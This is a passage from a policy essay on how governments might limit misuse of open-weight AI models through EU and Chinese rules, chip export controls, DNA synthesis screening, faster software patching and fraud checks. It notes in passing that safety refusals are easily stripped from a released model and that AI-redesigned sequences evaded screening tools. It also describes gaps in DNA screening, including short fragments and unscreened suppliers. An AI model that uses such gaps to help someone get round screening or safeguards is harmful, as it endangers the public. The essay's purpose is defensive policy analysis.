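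The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters for each token, so it crosses the threshold if Moonshot AI trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Developers of large models often use that many. K3's licence might disqualify it from the exemption anyway, because a licence that restricts use by large companies doesn't count as open-source under the European Commission's guidelines.

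The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, including by fining a developer or ordering it to withdraw a model from the market. Such an order could keep a model out of European products, though collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no European business would be hard. The rules also barely cover people who strip out safeguards. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes far less.

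China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to control content, and some providers must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules don't apply to a developer that offers no service to the Chinese public, and they don't stop a company from publishing weights for use abroad. A Chinese app can therefore run a model under strict content rules while a foreign host runs the same model without them.

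The Chinese government has promoted this spread. The House committees write that its State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If the government imposed the restrictions on overseas access it has reportedly considered, it could stop Chinese developers from publishing their best weights, which no American law can do. That would reduce leakage from future American limits. But China might make such a rule for commercial or military reasons and lift it when those reasons changed.

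### Where export controls can still work

American attempts to control the export of model weights have generally not covered published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to restrict the weights of certain closed models, but excluded any that were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

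Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages where a few parties control something scarce. Weights stop being a chokepoint once they are published, but the chips for training the next model still are one. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that officials can trace chips physically, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Besides chips, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) points to the memory and networking equipment that large clusters need.

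Chip controls can't make GLM-5.3 less dangerous, but they might delay its successor. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that the controls limited DeepSeek's computing power without stopping it from building competitive models. That is a good argument against expecting them to stop China from building such models permanently, but a weaker one against using them to gain months. FDD defends them on that basis, and Just Security concedes that they may gain that time. Smuggling reduces the gain. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through Megaspeed, and Huang said he had been unaware of it.

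The same controls do much less to stop people from running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

Limiting access to the best closed models could also restrain rivals, who need those models' answers to train their own by distillation. American officials call this copying theft of intellectual property. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a claim for breach of contract would usually be stronger, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A developer in China that bought Claude's answers through false accounts would be hard to sue.

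Hosts and download sites are the last point where governments can block a model, though doing so depends more on domestic law than on export controls. MacCarthy proposes banning any model that fails a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that don't work, but it also argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to act.

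The usual objection is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and other things that criminals still obtain, and that driving a model underground makes it harder to find. The comparison is imperfect because weights are much easier to copy than guns, but a ban imposed before a model spread would still keep it off the services that most people use. A ban imposed a month after GLM-5.3's release would have come too late to stop some of the people most likely to misuse it.

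MacCarthy concedes that foreign servers would remain out of reach, and proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market. Moonshot AI would then have something to lose, because it has been negotiating for a share of American cloud providers' income from K3, but a developer that earns nothing in the United States would not. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* also warns that very broad controls may push users to other jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models go.

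### Who would a common rule hurt?

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Sacks and other critics say rules for open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out competitors. The danger is real because a test costs a small company as much as a large one. If a test cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the test, and a startup with $10 million would spend half. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei proposes, would spare most startups. Mishcon de Reya calls that the right structure but argues that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone.

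Anthropic has also been accused of proposing rules that are too weak. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its rivals, while Hashim suspects it of wanting rules that don't burden Anthropic itself. A company could want both, which is a good reason to judge each proposal by whom it binds rather than by who supports it.

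Another objection is that the United States can't risk regulating while China doesn't. An article in Lawfare calls this one of two false assumptions behind American policy. The objection is certainly too broad. If a law had made every American developer match OpenAI's limits on Astra in September, they would have lost few customers, because security firms had no equal open-weight substitute. They would lose more as open-weight models caught up, so the rule would need regular review.

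Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones. The work on durable safeguards depends on that freedom, since researchers have to alter a model's weights to find out whether a safeguard survives.

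Identity checks on downloads would be a milder restriction, but according to an argument published in Just Security, they would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. A high threshold would leave most models available for research. Scientists who study the most dangerous abilities would still need the models above it, so a regulator could let vetted laboratories keep the full weights.

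## Which protections work whatever model is used?

Help from an AI model does no damage until someone acts on it. A person with instructions for building a virus still needs its genetic material, an intruder needs a computer with an unpatched security flaw, and a scammer needs somebody to send money. Protections at these points work whether the help came from a closed model, a copy of GLM-5.3 with its safety limits removed, or a textbook.

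In the earlier example of 100 attempts, a filter on a closed model averted only 22 units of harm once attackers had a good substitute. Suppose a protection outside the model stops half of all attempts. It averts 50 units on its own, or about 61 together with the filter. If everyone the filter blocked could switch to an equally good model, the filter would avert nothing, but the outside protection would still avert 50 units.

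### How DNA screening works

Biologists order custom DNA online from companies that build it chemically. Virus genomes are short compared with ours, and many are freely available online. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, which causes Covid-19, has about 30,000 units, called bases. Scientists who built the polio virus from scratch in 2002 paid $300,000 for the work. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field.

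Researchers compared more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt the making of a pathogen, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. A DNA supplier can see both the sequence and who is ordering it, while a pipette supplier can learn almost nothing from an order about what the buyer intends.

A DNA supplier that screens orders makes two checks. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution, has a plausible need for the material, and is not on a sanctions list. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. The supplier then ships the DNA or refuses the order, and can report a suspicious customer to the police.

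Checking sequences is cheap because several tools are free, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price with a human reviewer and less than 2 per cent with AI assistance.

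### How many suppliers have to screen?

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for compulsory screening, cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Screening the other 80 per cent gives less protection than the figure suggests, because an attacker chooses the supplier. About four companies control much of the bulk market, so most orders could be screened even if most suppliers did no screening.

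Sentinel Bio's staff want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders. They argue that partial coverage can work if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, because any order might then start an investigation. They compare this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it.

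A simplified version of their risk model shows how coverage matters. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, f the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and r the chance that a caught attempt ends the attacker's efforts, through arrest or discouragement. An attacker who picks suppliers at random succeeds on any one try with probability 1 − cf, and fails but tries again with probability cf(1 − r). Adding up all the tries, the chance of eventually getting the DNA is

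(1 − cf) / (1 − cf(1 − r))

The table uses illustrative values of 0.9 for f and 0.5 for r. It also uses the guide's figures for where suppliers of gene-length DNA are based: 25 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in the EU and 33 per cent in China.

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 36%, equal to all those in the US and EU | 81% |
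| 69%, equal to all those in the US, EU and China | 55% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves little, and American and European laws wouldn't be enough unless many suppliers elsewhere also screened. Hovde and colleagues report that in January 2026 only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the American government's voluntary framework, though others belong to an industry group whose members commit to screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues add in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) that many suppliers in poorer countries face no screening mandate.

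The table also assumes that attackers don't know which suppliers screen orders. Anyone who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen can order there, so Sentinel Bio's staff oppose publishing lists of suppliers that do.

### What does the law require?

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Honest researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, so the policy may produce a list of them, which an attacker could probably find too.

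The new U.S. DNA screening policy for federal grantees is much stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced, which relied on suppliers' own declarations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 bases or more with software verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

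It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut those that do. DNA suppliers face much the same competitive problem as closed AI developers, and some have asked for the same remedy. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two of the four largest suppliers, among the supporters of a Senate bill to require screening. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies can easily support this requirement because other companies would do the screening.

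Both chambers of Congress have bills, and California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules within the state. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws.

Screening of synthetic nucleic acids is voluntary in Britain, under the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. In August ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Screening in the EU is also largely voluntary. The proposed Biotech Act would require screening, record-keeping and reporting (White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*). In June, however, the member states had only begun discussing the regulation that contains those rules (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*).

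RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which Sentinel Bio commissioned, estimates annual benefits of €193 million from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from making EU funding conditional on screening, and €4.6 billion from a universal requirement. The universal requirement would avoid about €6 of losses for each euro spent. A British analysis found a benefit of £3.50 per pound. These ratios depend on how likely a catastrophe is, which is very hard to estimate because nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. The comparison between policies is more useful than the ratios. If it carried over to the United States, the November policy would deliver about a quarter of the benefit of a universal requirement.

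A national rule can also affect suppliers abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Sentinel Bio's staff spoke to a German supplier that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### What have tests of screening found?

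Sentinel Bio's staff ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome for delivery to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support the general finding. IFP also reports that some suppliers that claimed to screen did it poorly. The researchers withheld the unpublished studies to avoid showing attackers where to order, so outsiders can't check them.

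Screening software performs better than the industry. AI tools can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, and a study in *Science* found that such redesigns could get past screening. Developers then updated their tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a test of four updated tools on redesigned sequences cut into fragments. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 bases, and the other two improved after a further upgrade. For now, an attacker needs a careless supplier more than a clever redesign. That could change as biological models improve, so the effectiveness of screening depends on how good the attacker's model is, though not on whose model it is.

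*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes biosecurity experts who see other gaps in the American policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about DNA pieces shorter than 50 bases, which a skilled person could buy from several suppliers and join. To catch this, suppliers would have to compare orders, and IFP says there may be five times as many makers of short pieces as of gene-length DNA.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only to new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must not run a job unless a verified screening tool has authorised it, but laboratories can keep using their old ones. Gronvall also notes that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Someone who already has a live pathogen, for example, can modify it without ordering a whole genome.

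### Repairing software faster

Software has no equivalent of a DNA supplier, but an intruder with any model still needs a flaw to exploit. To remove a flaw, somebody has to find it, the software's maker has to write a fix, and every user has to install the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, as Mozilla's record with Mythos Preview showed, but installing the fixes depends on millions of separate users.

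An organisation that installs updates once a month waits about 15 days on average to apply a fix. Weekly updates cut the wait to three and a half days and daily ones to 12 hours, which is how long GLM-5.3 took to build its fastest attack on Firefox. Moving from monthly to weekly updates removes three-quarters of the exposure but still leaves a determined attacker enough time to build an attack.

Organisations often take far longer to install updates. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that spread by itself and locked people's files, disrupted hospitals across England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. But owners have good reasons to be cautious. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A maker can reduce that risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first, though the rest then have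 to wait longer for it. This doesn't help a hospital if only the manufacturer may alter its scanner, or a factory if the maker of its software has closed.

Such organisations can instead make a flaw less useful to attackers. They can separate old machines from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures work best against long attacks. The simulated company network in the British government's tests took 32 steps to take over. If an attacker had only one try and a 97 per cent chance of success at each step, independent of the others, the whole attack would succeed 38 per cent of the time. If better defences cut the chance at each step to 93 per cent, it would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Real attackers can retry, but each failure gives defenders another chance to notice them.

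### Checking identities before money moves

AI-written letters and cloned voices make fraud more convincing, but the fraudster still has to get into an account or persuade someone to pay. A bank can protect accounts with passkeys, which are digital keys stored on a customer's phone or security device. Passkeys work only with the bank's real website, so a customer fooled by a perfect copy of the site can't give the key away, however good the model used in the scam.

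Checks based on personal facts are much weaker. After the South Korean break-ins, thieves could have known some customers' phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, so reciting them would do little to prove a caller's identity.

A passkey also doesn't help when the real customer makes the payment. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent scammers about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. A rule requiring employees to confirm large payments by calling a number already on file could have stopped this, whichever model made the video. Banks can also delay unusual transfers and check that the recipient's name matches the account.

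Such checks annoy honest customers and cost money. A check that costs $4 in staff time pays for itself if it stops at least one $2,000 fraud in every 500 payments checked. But a bank has little reason to pay for checks if it doesn't bear the loss from fraud. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, with the cost split between the sending and receiving banks. This gives both the victim's bank and the swindler's bank a reason to pay for checks.

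### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives the general argument for such measures in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The most advanced model costs more to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. A government could therefore track the few companies at the frontier, but to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading, it would have to watch more and more people who need less and less equipment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls avoided this problem because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

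Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to build defences. These include DNA screening, stocks of protective equipment, broad vaccines, help for the operators of critical infrastructure, and plans for recovering from large cyberattacks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes harder as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

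This argument is compatible with product limits. Toner favours keeping frontier models private for a while, because that lengthens the buffer. The other way to lengthen it is to forecast a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts before anyone has released a model with that ability.

Closed developers are well placed to do both, since they see new abilities first. If open-weight models are five months behind, a developer that warns defenders two months before release gives them seven months to prepare. The developer needs to tell defenders what the model can do, and some defenders need access to the model itself. Project Glasswing gave large software makers this access. Makers of DNA screening tools could use the same kind of access to test their software against new AI-designed sequences. Hospitals and regional banks would need both a list of flaws and outside staff to help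 repair them.

Developers could also share the work of checking users. Sentinel Bio is supporting a credential that a biologist would obtain once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. That would reduce the delays legitimate researchers face from limits on both DNA orders and AI use.

### Is there enough time?

The American DNA screening policy is a discouraging test case. President Trump ordered a revised framework in May 2025, and the White House issued it 15 months after its deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order. That is three to seven times as long as the four-to-ten-month lag, even though the measure has bipartisan support and the software is free. Even then, NIST's work depends on funding it may not get.

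Preparation for biological misuse therefore can't wait until a closed model shows a dangerous skill. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving them meaningful help. A trial that Sentinel Bio helped fund suggests there may still be some time left. In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus. But the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

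Later defences take even longer. Covid-19 vaccines reached people faster than any previous vaccine, but IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Toner accepts that the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly, if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make already-downloaded models much more capable.

Some harms also can't be stopped at a later point. A stalker's message does harm when the victim reads it, and a fake sexual image does harm when other people see it. A social network can remove the image and ban the account, but it can't remove files that people share privately. The remaining options mostly come after the harm, such as prosecuting the sender or ordering websites to delete the images.
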